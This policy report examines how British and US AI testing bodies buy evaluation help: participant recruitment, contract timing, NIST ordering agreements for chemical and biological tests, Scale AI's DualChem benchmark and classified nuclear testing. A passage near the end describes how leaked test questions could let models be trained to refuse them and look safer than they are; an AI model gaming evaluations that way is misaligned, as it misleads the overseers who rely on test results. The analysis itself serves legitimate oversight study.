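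In August 2025 DSIT bought a much narrower service from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. Two firms bid for the £5 million contract. DSIT (2025) asked for participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 "human impacts" studies, which look at how AI affects the people who use it. The uplift studies would average 200 people, each taking part for about four hours. Most of the human impacts studies would need about 1,000 people, but some might need as few as 400 or as many as 25,000, each taking part for 10 to 90 minutes.

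Prolific recruits and pays the participants and provides a platform for communicating with them. This is one part of producing a human baseline, and the notice does not ask Prolific to design the studies or interpret their results. AISI can therefore check this purchase more easily than the other large ones, by counting the participants supplied and seeing how well they match its request. Recruiting in bulk may also save time, because AISI can start a study without arranging a new contract.

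The price looks high for the hours involved. The uplift studies would take about 16,000 hours of participants' time, and forty impact studies of 1,000 people for 90 minutes each would take another 60,000. Even at that upper end of 76,000 hours, £5 million works out at about £66 an hour, far more than most online volunteers earn. AISI may have expected to need specialists or several very large studies, or the £5 million may be a ceiling it does not expect to reach.

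The four-hour sessions are also too short to show whether weeks of a model's advice would make a novice competent in a laboratory. The studies can show whether a novice with a model writes a better plan or solves a computer problem faster.

### How quickly the help came

For six of the contracts, DSIT published both the date when bids closed and the date of the award or signature.

| Supplier and work | Route | Bids closed | Award or signature | Days between | Notice published | Record |
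|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter Society, evaluation fund | Call-off | 9 October 2024 | 21 October 2024 | 12 | 9 October 2025 | DSIT |
| RAND Europe, infrastructure risks | Call-off | 5 December 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 14 | 29 January 2026 | DSIT |
| Faculty, survey of safeguards | Call-off | 16 September 2024 | 16 October 2024 | 30 | 13 November 2024 | DSIT |
| Capgemini, business partner | Call-off | 12 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 37 | 6 January 2025 | DSIT |
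| Rethink Priorities, cyber exercises | Call-off | 22 August 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 103 | 2 October 2025 | DSIT |
| Deloitte, chemistry tests | Full tender | 13 September 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 150 | 17 February 2025 | DSIT |

All five call-offs were faster than the full tender, though Rethink Priorities waited more than three months for a contract worth £545,000 and Smarter Society waited 12 days for one worth four times as much. The full tender took 181 days from advertisement to signature, and bidders spent only 31 of them preparing their offers. Most of the delay came after DSIT had the bids. It had asked bidders to keep their offers open for three months, but it signed almost two months after that period ended. One slow tender doesn't prove much, but it suggests that DSIT could save more time by deciding faster than by avoiding advertisements.

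Even the 12-day call-off took longer than AISI's automated tests of a new model usually take, so this route suits only work ordered in advance.

DSIT published four of the six notices in the table within six weeks of the award, but the other two took much longer. The Smarter Society notice came out 353 days after the award, more than six months after the work had ended. The notice for Rethink Priorities' cyber exercises came out 303 days after the award, two days after the contract expired. DSIT published these two within a week of each other in October 2025, which suggests it was clearing a backlog.

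When other firms bid for the £5 million contract in 2025, DSIT had not yet disclosed that Rethink Priorities was already building cyber tests for AISI. A rival that knew this might have partnered with another firm or decided not to bid.

Three of the notices are also easy to miss when searching the registers by subject. DSIT filed the notice for the cyber exercises under "surveillance system" and misspelled the supplier's name. It titled the Prolific notice "5000000" and the SaferAI notice "Justification".

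### When a supplier is hard to replace

In June 2026 DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract for "specialist security and programme delivery support" at AISI. DSIT (2026) said the award was needed for "immediate continuity of delivery" on work already under way. It published notice of its intention to award the contract on 16 June, the award on 22 June and the contract details on 6 July. AISI holds private tests and confidential information about unreleased models, so a lapse in its security could do serious damage, even though this contract was not for evaluation work.

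Avella had received a similar award the previous autumn. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a "continuation of service" worth £98,736 for the three months from 31 October 2025, during which Avella was to pass on its cyber security expertise to a permanent member of staff. The price later rose to £164,560, according to Stotles' *Service of a cyber security expert (Amended)*. That is exactly the cost of five months at the original monthly rate, so DSIT seems to have extended the handover by two months. The legal ground was that a new supplier would provide a different or incompatible service. TenderTracker's *Service of a cyber security expert (Amended)* (2026) lists DSIT as the buyer and dates the amended notice to 29 June 2026.

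AISI does not appear in the records of the earlier contract, so that work may have been for another part of DSIT. If it was the same service, the department still needed Avella more than seven months after starting a handover that was planned to take three.

There is a reasonable case for the June award. A new security specialist needs time to learn the systems and may need clearance, and a gap in protection could do more harm than a few months of an uncompeted contract. But this argument gets stronger each time DSIT uses it, because every extension gives Avella more knowledge of AISI that its rivals lack.

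Unless Avella's previous work ended unexpectedly, DSIT also knew when it would end and could have started a competition in time. In 2024 AISI bought penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems, through a separate government list for cyber security. DSIT wanted that supplier to test up to 20 applications as needed, which is easier to hand over than work inside a team. Still, DSIT had a route to other security firms through that list. On the public evidence, late planning looks like a more likely cause of the urgency in June 2026 than a lack of other capable suppliers.

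Earlier suppliers also did well in the competitions. Seven organisations won the nine competed contracts. Faculty and Rethink Priorities had already worked for the Taskforce or AISI, a RAND team had been a Taskforce partner, and Deloitte won its biology contract before its chemistry one. A firm that has done good work should have an advantage, so their success does not necessarily mean that DSIT depends on them. Rethink Priorities beat 17 other bids, so DSIT would have had other bidders to turn to if the firm had failed. Replacing Deloitte might have been harder, since it beat only two.

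Founders Pledge, which raises donations for work of this kind, argues that AISI and its American and European counterparts need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. Even if that is true, they can choose what kind of help to rely on. If AISI depends on what a contractor's employee knows about its systems, and not just on tests it can run itself, it has to keep paying the contractor or train someone else.

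### What grants added

AISI used grants to fund research that it could not have specified in advance. It selected 20 projects for its first scheme, which covered systemic safety. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) explains that these grants were meant to help society manage the changes that AI might bring, while AISI's evaluations dealt with the models themselves. The government earmarked £8.5 million for the scheme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

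The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, supported work closer to testing. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad for research on problems such as cyberattacks and ways to get around a model's safeguards. Successful applicants worked with AISI's experts, and AISI hoped to use some of the results when testing real models.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund was slow to award money. The institute allowed up to 12 weeks for a first decision, typically four to six for a full application, 12 more for a funding decision and another four to start work after signing. The process could take almost eight months, and applicants would normally receive the money only when the research was finished, which is hard on a small nonprofit with salaries to pay. The fund drew more than a hundred applications in its first three months. The institute's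 *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced changes after applicants asked for a clearer and faster process. DSIT (2025) gives 1 August 2025 as the closing date.

The largest scheme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute funded 60 of them, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. Few of those researchers would have joined a government list of AI suppliers to bid for work that someone else had specified.

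The Alignment Project, funded by a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, awarded more than £27 million in that round, well above the total for the nine competed contracts. Funding from a company would be a serious problem in a test of that company's own model, but it matters less for research on methods that any developer or government can use.

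## The US agreements for chemical and biological tests

In autumn 2024, the US AI Safety Institute started looking for help with chemistry and biology, while DSIT was trying to buy much the same help through a full tender. NIST, the institute's parent agency, signed five basic ordering agreements for the work in August 2025, two months after the institute became CAISI.

### How a basic ordering agreement works

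In a basic ordering agreement, an agency and a supplier negotiate the terms of any future order, a description of the services, and a method for working out prices. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Basic ordering agreements* (2026), the agreement "is not a contract", and the agency may not promise to order anything. It suits an agency that expects to need a type of service often but can't yet specify the items, quantities or prices. Model testing fits that description because nobody knows a year ahead what the next model will be able to do.

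When the agency needs something, it writes an order that incorporates the agreed terms. If CAISI wants 200 questions about failed cell cultures, for example, an official has to seek competing offers for that order or justify in writing why not, as if the agreement did not exist. The official also has to make sure that using the agreement does not disadvantage other bidders. Work normally cannot start until the two sides have settled the price. It can start earlier under a ceiling price, but only if the agreement has a procedure for settling the final price soon afterwards or the need is "compelling and unusually urgent". The agreement specifies when the order becomes a binding contract, such as when the supplier accepts it.

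The agency therefore avoids renegotiating its standard terms each time, but it still has to write a specification, find the money, run a competition and agree on a price.

### From the first notice to the first order

NIST began with market research, asking interested firms to describe their experience by 13 November 2024. It announced the purchase on 2 April 2025 as solicitation 1333ND25QNB100143, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). Some contract databases give 22 April instead, because NIST uploaded the request for quotations, the document that firms bid on, that day.

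| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2024 | Replies to market research due | |
| 2 April 2025 | First notice of the purchase | 140 |
| 22 April 2025 | Request for quotations | 20 |
| 17 June 2025 | Final deadline for bids | 56 |
| 14 August 2025 | Award of five agreements | 58 |
| 17 October 2025 | First recorded order | 64 |

The process took 338 days. The longest wait came before the first notice, while a new administration was taking office. In its market research, NIST had justified the work by citing President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and NIST left it out of the April notice.

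NIST used simplified buying procedures, which involve less paperwork than a full negotiated tender, and let any firm compete. But it still lacked approvals required under Executive Order 14222, part of the administration's cost-cutting drive. NIST warned bidders that it could not make an award without these approvals and that it might cancel the purchase without paying their costs. Even a winning bidder would get an agreement that guaranteed no work. Deloitte can bear these risks more easily than a small nonprofit can.

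Bidders also had many questions, which NIST answered in three amendments. On 29 May a fourth amendment changed the statement of work and the instructions to bidders, and moved the deadline to 17 June, according to NIST. In April NIST had set the deadline for 9 May. The warning about missing approvals remained. NIST presumably obtained the approvals before making the awards in August, but the dates do not show how much of the final 58-day wait the approvals caused.

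### Five suppliers and $3 million

The five suppliers were Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. NIST announced a "Total Agreement Ceiling Value" of $3 million, with a first period from 18 August 2025 to 17 August 2026 and four optional one-year extensions.

The five agreements probably share one $3 million ceiling. NIST announced them together and gave one total. Five separate ceilings would also have come to $15 million, twice the usual limit for this kind of simplified purchase at the time. However, Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a commercial contracts database, shows a $3 million ceiling on SecureBio's own agreement. The database may have copied the shared figure to each supplier's record. Signature Science (2025) said CAISI would award orders under its agreement "under a $3M ceiling",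 which could be true whether the ceiling is shared or separate.

If the five suppliers share the ceiling and NIST uses every extension, NIST could spend an average of up to $600,000 a year across all five, but it doesn't have to spend any. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for one specialist, $600,000 would pay for fewer than two people. DSIT committed more than $600,000 to a single year of chemistry tests from Deloitte.

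The suppliers have different backgrounds. Battelle is a large research nonprofit in Ohio that helps run several national laboratories. It also does a great deal of weapons defence work. HigherGov's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Testing, Analytics, and Sustainment for CIISD* lists one Marine Corps order worth up to $125 million. Deloitte Consulting is the American side of the firm that bought Gryphon Scientific in 2024, so the Gryphon team that advised Britain's Taskforce may now be available to CAISI under Deloitte's name. The background of Frontier Design Group, in Alexandria, Virginia, is less clear, because NIST gave only the suppliers' names and addresses and did not explain why it chose them.

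SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit in Massachusetts that also works for AI developers. Signature Science, a Texas consultancy owned by the Southwest Research Institute, has offered AI safety services since 2023. Its chemical and biological threat experts red-team models and check whether the answers are scientifically correct. It also runs uplift studies in a laboratory. The company says its red-teamers work with developers, so at least two of the five may have clients whose models CAISI tests.

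Federal Compass lists only one order, which went to SecureBio for $331,800 and took effect on 17 October 2025. That is about 11% of the ceiling and slightly less than IFP's estimate of the cost of one specialist for a year. The listing does not describe the work. The money could have paid for a modest set of questions or several short red-teaming exercises, but a large laboratory study would probably have cost more.

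It is unclear whether CAISI has placed further orders, with SecureBio or anyone else, or whether NIST extended the agreements in August 2026.

### What NIST wanted from them

The market research of autumn 2024 gives a good idea of the work, although NIST later revised the statement of work. NIST listed six tasks and let each firm offer as many as it liked. It wanted:

- question-and-answer sets for automated testing
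- red-teaming, including the implications for national security
- laboratory uplift studies using harmless "proxy" tasks
- evaluations of models before and after release
- new testing methods, including automated tests based on the results of uplift studies
- methods for assessing how well models can design biological molecules or organisms

The fifth task is especially relevant to speed because uplift studies are too slow to repeat for every new model. If a supplier could find automated questions that predict the result of an uplift study, CAISI could run those instead and reserve laboratory studies for models that scored unusually well. This works only if the questions still predict the results for new models. A model might answer more questions correctly without helping a novice any more in the laboratory, so someone would have to repeat the laboratory study from time to time.

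NIST listed eight groups of abilities to test, such as suggesting promising ideas for new chemical or biological agents, helping someone get around biosecurity measures, and supplying the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Firms needed experience of assessing frontier models for chemical or biological risk, and NIST would not count experience of assessing AI for hospitals or drug companies. This requirement makes sense, but in 2024 few organisations could have met it without having worked for a developer or the British government, so NIST was buying expertise from a small group that developers had helped to train.

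CAISI kept some chemical and biological testing in-house. The center, now called CAISSI after its latest name change, updated its careers page in September 2026. The page describes an in-house chemical and biological team that writes, runs and interprets evaluations, so the center has staff who can judge a supplier's work. But neither that team nor any other on the page was hiring, so contracts may be the main way to get more testing done for now.

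### Who owns the questions

The clauses in the agreement and in each order determine who may use a purchased test, not the form of the agreement.

Federal buyers have two standard clauses for data that a supplier first produces under a contract. Under "Rights in Data—General", both the government and the supplier can use, copy and publish the data, unless the contract restricts the supplier. Under "Rights in Data—Special Works", the supplier needs written permission to use the data for anything other than the contract. The second clause is much safer for a secret test because, with only the first, a supplier could write questions for CAISI and then sell them to the developer whose model CAISI plans to test.

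NIST bought these as commercial services, for which the government normally gets only the technical data rights that ordinary customers get. An agency that wants exclusive use of a test therefore has to ask for it. If SecureBio had already written some of the test questions for another client, CAISI could get a licence to use them but could not make them secret again.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why it matters to keep test questions private. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had rated its new model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a public software benchmark, the model came within 12 percentage points of Opus 4.8. On a private benchmark that CAISI had written itself, which tests rewriting programs in another language, the gap was 19 points, and CAISI judged the model significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The two benchmarks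 measure different skills, so leaked questions may not explain the whole difference between the gaps. But CAISI could rule out leaks as an explanation for the private score only because it had not shared the questions.

The biology test in that assessment was also private and written by CAISI. It measured how often a model answered sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. Any of the five suppliers could presumably help check accuracy, but CAISI credited none of them in the report. As with the British contracts, the purchases are hard to trace to a published result.

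Forty days after choosing the five suppliers, NIST started looking for another source of test data. Its *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) described a contractor that would write datasets, check or label datasets that the government supplied, and translate text between any two of about 20 languages. The subjects ranged from chemistry and biology to fraud and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. CAISI would set the size and quality of each dataset in a separate order.

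The checking service would let CAISI have one firm write biology questions and another check whether they were correct and relevant. Deloitte's British chemistry contract lacked this separation. NIST planned to make the contractor report accuracy and agreement between translators, but it announced no such measures for the scientific questions, where a mistake could do more harm. The notice was only market research and did not commit NIST to buying anything.

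### A company to run the models

In February 2026 NIST looked for a company to help with another step, running the model. The company would host open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters ("weights") so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test such a model, but it needs many specialised chips at short notice.

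NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) listed seven requirements. Among other things, the host had to make each new model available within the first few business days after its release, and increase capacity quickly without CAISI reserving it all in advance. It also had to use a checklist to confirm it was running each model correctly, since a badly configured model can look weaker than it is. The host could not retain any data from CAISI's use of the models, which would include CAISI's private test questions.

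NIST revised the notice on 10 March and extended the deadline for replies to 16 March. It added direct access to the chips, so that CAISI could run its own software on them, and the ability to prompt models without the formatting that chat services normally add. It also required the host to keep all equipment, storage and processing in the United States, and set out detailed security controls for sensitive government information. These additions would give CAISI more control over its tests, but probably ruled out some of the cheaper hosting services.

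NIST planned to request quotations in the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 31 March, and to award a contract by 30 June. The new deadline for replies was 15 days before the end of that quarter. There is no public sign of a request for quotations or an award.

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, eight days after the planned award date. It downloaded the model and ran it on its "own cloud-based servers" rather than using other companies' services for running Z.ai's models. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had reported. It therefore tested an important new model without the kind of hosting service it had first described in February. This doesn't prove that the purchase fell through. CAISI may have rented the servers from a company that met the revised requirements, or it may have concluded that it could do the job well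 enough itself.

### Whether agreeing terms early saved time

NIST's experience gives limited support to LawAI's case for signing agreements in advance, although a single recorded order is little evidence.

CAISI placed its first recorded order under the agreements, with SecureBio, 198 days after NIST first announced the purchase. During that time OpenAI and Anthropic released at least four major models: OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September.

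NIST only had to set up the agreements once, so a fairer test is how long an order takes after the terms are in place. In this case it took 64 days, longer than the average gap of 55 days between those releases. But CAISI might have been able to place an order sooner. It may not have asked for anything straight away, and the order came in the third week of a new fiscal year, so it may have been waiting for money.

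CAISI's own tests are much faster. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 after its release on 16 June 2026, and it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, in the same month it came out. A supplier that starts work after a release can hardly contribute to a 22-day assessment unless CAISI already has an order running.

Most of what CAISI wanted to buy, however, does not have to arrive that quickly. It can use a good set of biology questions on one model after another, so a slow purchase can still be worthwhile. But the questions may become too easy while the next purchase is under way. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved every problem on one public mathematics benchmark and four other models got at least 97%, so a test like that is no longer useful for comparing strong models. If it takes most of a year to replace a biology test that has become too easy, CAISI could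 go through several model releases without a useful test.

CAISI bought cyber tests more quickly. NIST asked for replies to its market research on these tests by 31 January 2025, 79 days later than for chemistry and biology, but the cyber work started first, on 1 September 2025. According to HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025), NIST gave a one-year order worth up to $2.1 million to Analygence, a small business in Maryland. The cyber purchase took 213 days from market research to the start of work, against 338 for SecureBio's order, and was worth about six times as much.

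NIST could do this because it already had a standing contract for cybersecurity support, under which approved firms compete for orders, and two of them bid. This supports LawAI's general point, since having the arrangement ready in advance saved time. The drawback was that NIST could choose only from firms it had admitted for a broader kind of cybersecurity work. It had no similar contract for biology and had to create one. NIST agreed to pay Analygence for hours worked, which lets CAISI change the tasks as models improve but leaves it with more of the risk if the work goes slowly.

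The agreements for chemistry and biology could be useful if CAISI places orders often. But if each order were the size of SecureBio's, a shared ceiling would cover only nine over five years. The suppliers also have little reason to keep experts free for orders that may not come. To get help within days, CAISI would probably need to pay a few specialists to stay available, or keep a small order open at all times and change the questions as new models appear.

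## Scale AI's research agreement with the US testing center

Scale AI, a San Francisco company, sells training data to AI developers and tests their models. In February 2025 it signed a CRADA, a joint research agreement, with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. NIST pays SecureBio and Analygence for their work, but it cannot pay Scale under this agreement.

### What a CRADA allows

The law on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) lets each side contribute staff, services, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but only the outside partner may contribute money. A CRADA is not a procurement contract, so NIST did not have to hold a competition like the one it held for chemical and biological tests.

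Scale keeps the patent on anything its employees invent under the agreement and normally gives the government a free licence. For inventions by NIST's employees, Scale can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use, though the government can still use the invention. A set of chemistry questions is not an invention, so its ownership depends mostly on the agreement's wording, which neither side seems to have published. Without a special clause, Scale would probably own the questions its chemists wrote.

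NIST must not disclose trade secrets that Scale brings to the project. It may also withhold information produced by the joint work for up to five years, if that information would have been a trade secret had it come from Scale. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US law, the limit is 30 years for special cases such as certain nuclear information. Five years should be long enough for most AI tests, which tend to become too easy well before then.

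### From a testing service to a chemistry benchmark

Scale AI's *Company Updates & Technology Articles* dates the announcement of its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to 10 February 2025. FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, reported at the time that Scale was the first third-party evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. Developers of any size could volunteer their models for tests that Scale and the institute would design together. CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Partners with Scale AI on AI Model Testing* (2025) listed mathematics, reasoning and coding as the main subjects. Scale AI promised to give interested companies more details within weeks. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive.

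It is unclear whether any developer used this service. The first benchmark from the agreement, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, about 20 and a half months after the announcement. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that Scale had asked which area of national security to start with and the government chose chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

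DSIT happened to sign its British chemistry contract with Deloitte on the day of Scale's announcement. Even with the optional extension, Deloitte was probably due to finish more than two months before DualChem appeared. Scale has not said when it started on chemistry, so it may have spent some of the 625 days on other work. Still, DSIT could set deadlines because it was paying Deloitte, and NIST probably had less power to hurry Scale, which it wasn't paying.

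On the other hand, the US center has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart, so a benchmark that takes only some staff time is attractive to it.

### What DualChem measures

"Dual-use" knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A method for purifying a compound may be useful to both a drug researcher and a poisoner. Earlier safety tests often asked for something openly harmful, so a model could pass by recognising the request and refusing it. Scale wanted realistic questions whose purpose was ambiguous.

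*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), Scale's own account of the benchmark, describes 600 questions written by chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees. Reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked each question before Scale included it. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management. CAISSI and other government specialists advised on the scope and how to classify the questions. Scale ran the benchmark on more than 30 frontier models and published the results itself.

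The models answered correctly about 50% of the time on average, and the best reached about 67%. They often recognised that a question was potentially dual-use but still gave substantive answers to most of the questions. Flagging a question was only weakly related to refusing it.

This is less alarming than it may sound, because Scale designed the questions so that an honest chemist might ask them, and a model that refused them all would be useless to that chemist. It is more worrying that the researchers did not find models refusing more when the risk was high and the benefit low, and answering more in the opposite case. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that her team had expected this pattern.

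Experts labelled example scenarios as benign or harmful, and Scale asked the models to score each scenario's severity. The models' scores matched the experts' judgements only weakly. Sehwag doesn't report how many experts rated each example, what scale they used for risk and benefit, or how often they agreed. If the experts often disagreed, even a very good model could not have matched them closely.

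Her account also leaves out how Scale graded the answers, which makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. If the questions were multiple-choice with four options, a model could get 25% by guessing, and 50% would be a modest score. If graders marked open answers against a rubric, 50% could mean the model gave a good deal of useful help. The meaning of the figures also depends on whether a person or another language model did the grading, and whether Scale checked those marks against an expert's.

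*ChemGuard-MS* (2026), an academic audit of 22 models, avoids some of the difficulty with expert labels. It used 100 compounds in a risk group and 200 for comparison, and tested whether models that mentioned a compound's regulatory status when identifying it also withheld help with making or buying it in a separate task. Anyone can look up whether a chemical is regulated, so outsiders can check that part of the test more easily than DualChem's expert ratings.

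### What it can't show about uplift

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry on dual-use tasks. They scored about 32% by themselves and about 48% with a language model's help. With that help, they did about as well as the average model did alone on the benchmark, and much worse than the best model. If the tasks were comparable, either the participants had a weaker model or they did not make full use of a strong one.

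*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in biology. It compared novices who had language models with a control group who had only the internet, on tasks that in some cases took up to 13 hours. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

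Several of the researchers on that study worked at Scale, so the company knows how to run this kind of comparison. For DualChem, though, Sehwag doesn't give a sample size or time limit, or say whether the chemists could search the internet when they worked without a model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tests should measure the risk a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. If the chemists had no search engine when they worked without a model, part of the 16-point gain may come from information they could have found online.

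People with chemistry degrees are not novices either, though Sehwag told FedScoop the aim was to measure how much a novice could gain. A graduate with bad intentions is a reasonable attacker to study. However, the result may not apply to an untrained person, who has more to learn from a model but may be unable to spot its mistakes.

Someone with a correct written answer also still has much to do before they have made a chemical. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which models gave novices no measurable advantage in biology laboratory work. This was partly because the models often gave wrong advice, and newer models gave better advice on the same work. So accuracy on written questions probably matters for real uplift, but testing it can't replace a laboratory study.

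Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. DualChem supports the claim that models can give relevant written help with ambiguous chemistry questions. It doesn't show how much access to a model raises a person's chance of producing a weapon.

### Scale's clients and Meta's stake

Scale has to pay for its work under the agreement from other income, and AI developers are among its main customers. On 5 October 2026, 23 days before DualChem, its research arm, Scale Labs, published the software behind Scale's training environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. Scale therefore helps make models more capable and also publishes tests of their capabilities. Scale says that OpenAI now recommends one of its coding benchmarks.

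The agreement has commercial value for Scale even without government money. In 2025 the company advertised "AISI-approved" evaluations, which presumably made them more attractive to developers. A successful benchmark could also lead to paid government work. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could easily build more tests like DualChem in any field the government cares about.

In June 2025, four months after the announcement, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for about $14 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to work for Meta, as did Summer Yue, the research director who had called the agreement a "landmark step". Google and OpenAI reportedly began to cut back their business with Scale, which suggests that Meta's rivals took seriously the risk of sharing information with a company it partly owned.

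Scale AI served many developers when the institute chose it as a partner, but soon afterward a single developer held almost half its shares. It is not clear whether NIST changed the agreement in response. The law on CRADAs requires agencies to guard against conflicts of interest among their own employees, but it does not specifically address partners that have a stake in the models being tested.

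Scale replies that the government, not Scale, should decide what the results mean for policy. Fenkell said the government "has to be the one to make the analysis of the report" and then make the policy decisions. Under Scale AI's proposed framework for national security testing, outside evaluators would design and run the tests and deliver the findings, and government specialists would interpret them.

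This division would limit Scale's influence but not remove it. An official reading the report can't easily notice a question that Scale left out or a grading rule that favours one model's style of answer. With DualChem, Scale also published its own analysis, which concluded that refusals alone may not be a sufficient safeguard. No separate analysis by CAISI appears to be public. The center could check Scale's grading by regrading a sample, if Scale has given it the questions, the answers and the models' responses.

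### Whether the questions are really held out

Fenkell gave the usual reason for keeping test questions private, which is that models "overfit" to tests they have already seen. He said Scale made sure no model had seen the DualChem questions before, so that the government could trust the results. Other evaluators do the same. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, publishes scores for misuse tests but keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data.

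Scale helped write a public alternative, the 2024 WMDP benchmark, which includes multiple-choice chemistry questions that anyone can download. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on one of Meta's models, used 408 of them. Four models scored between 64.6% and 76.5%, but a reader can't tell how much their scores depended on having seen the questions in training. Private questions largely remove this doubt when a model's developer has no connection with Scale.

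They don't remove it for Scale's clients or for Meta. The same company holds the questions and sells training data, and only its internal rules keep the two apart. Even if nobody copies a question, a chemist who wrote for DualChem could later write training examples for a developer on the same topics and in the same style. Former employees may also remember parts of a test. There is no evidence that any of this has happened with DualChem, but outsiders cannot check.

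Some exposure of test questions is hard to avoid, even when the evaluator has no conflict of interest. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually sends the questions to the developer's servers. The developer may not see the answer key, but it could keep the questions unless it has agreed not to.

A leak would affect DualChem's accuracy and refusal scores differently. Training a model on the right answers would raise its accuracy and make it look more dangerous, which few developers would want. They could instead train it to refuse the leaked questions, which would make it look safer without necessarily changing how it handles new ones. DualChem's refusal results therefore deserve more suspicion than its accuracy results, especially once developers have had time to react to the first release.

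DualChem is best treated as held out from the public and from developers without ties to Scale, but not reliably from Scale's clients or Meta. CAISSI could check for leaks by writing extra questions of the same kind and difficulty and never showing them to Scale. If a model did much better on Scale's questions than on CAISSI's, or refused far more of Scale's, that would suggest a leak. The check would need a fair number of questions. At scores near 50%, the margin of error is about four percentage points for 600 questions and ten for 100, so a set of 100 could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

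CAISI would still have to send its questions to the developers of closed models. Another research agreement may eventually help. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced joint research with OpenMined, the former Taskforce partner, whose software lets organisations run computations together without pooling their data. If such methods become practical for large models, CAISI could test a closed model on its private questions without revealing them to the developer.

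## US national laboratories and tests that need weapons knowledge

Sending a private chemistry question to a developer's servers may spoil the question for later tests, but sending one about nuclear weapon design could be a crime. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whoever wrote it, unless the government has declassified it. People may see it only if they have the right clearance and need it for their work, and they must keep it on approved computers.

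### Why few people can grade the answers

These rules affect almost every step of a nuclear evaluation. A question may be classified because it shows which part of a weapon is hard to get right, and the correct answer may be classified too. If a model gives a figure for the size of a component, only someone who knows the real figure can say whether the answer would help a bomb-maker, and telling the developer that the figure was too high would reveal part of the secret. The model's answer might itself be restricted data, in which case most of the developer's staff could not lawfully read the transcript, even though they would have to fix the problem.

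A commercial testing firm could get its staff cleared and build a secure office, as many defence contractors do, but it would also need people who know how nuclear weapons work. Most of these people work or used to work at the government's weapons laboratories.

Chemistry and biology have no equivalent of restricted data. Most virology is published in journals, which is why CAISI can order biology questions from commercial suppliers. The classified material is mainly intelligence about who is trying to make chemical or biological weapons, along with some defensive research. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, asked for safeguards so that other countries would not mistake classified tests for weapons development. A secret project to measure how well a model helps people make biological weapons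 could look like a violation of the international treaty that bans them.

NSM-25 gave the US AI Safety Institute the lead on unclassified tests for all risks except nuclear ones. It assigned tests for nuclear risk to the Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA was to build a facility for tests that use restricted data and threat intelligence, and to work out how to move a developer's model into it securely. By late April 2025 the department was supposed to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. NNSA would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more ability. The department also had until July 2025 to set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests.

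In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the orders behind this plan, NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Its public text does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological tests, so the 30-day target is gone unless a classified document has restored it. The classified annex that the administration promised within 90 days may have done so. The Department of Energy's *AI*, an undated web page, describes NNSA as the government's lead for nuclear and radiological tests of frontier models, but it may predate the memorandum.

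### The TRAINS taskforce

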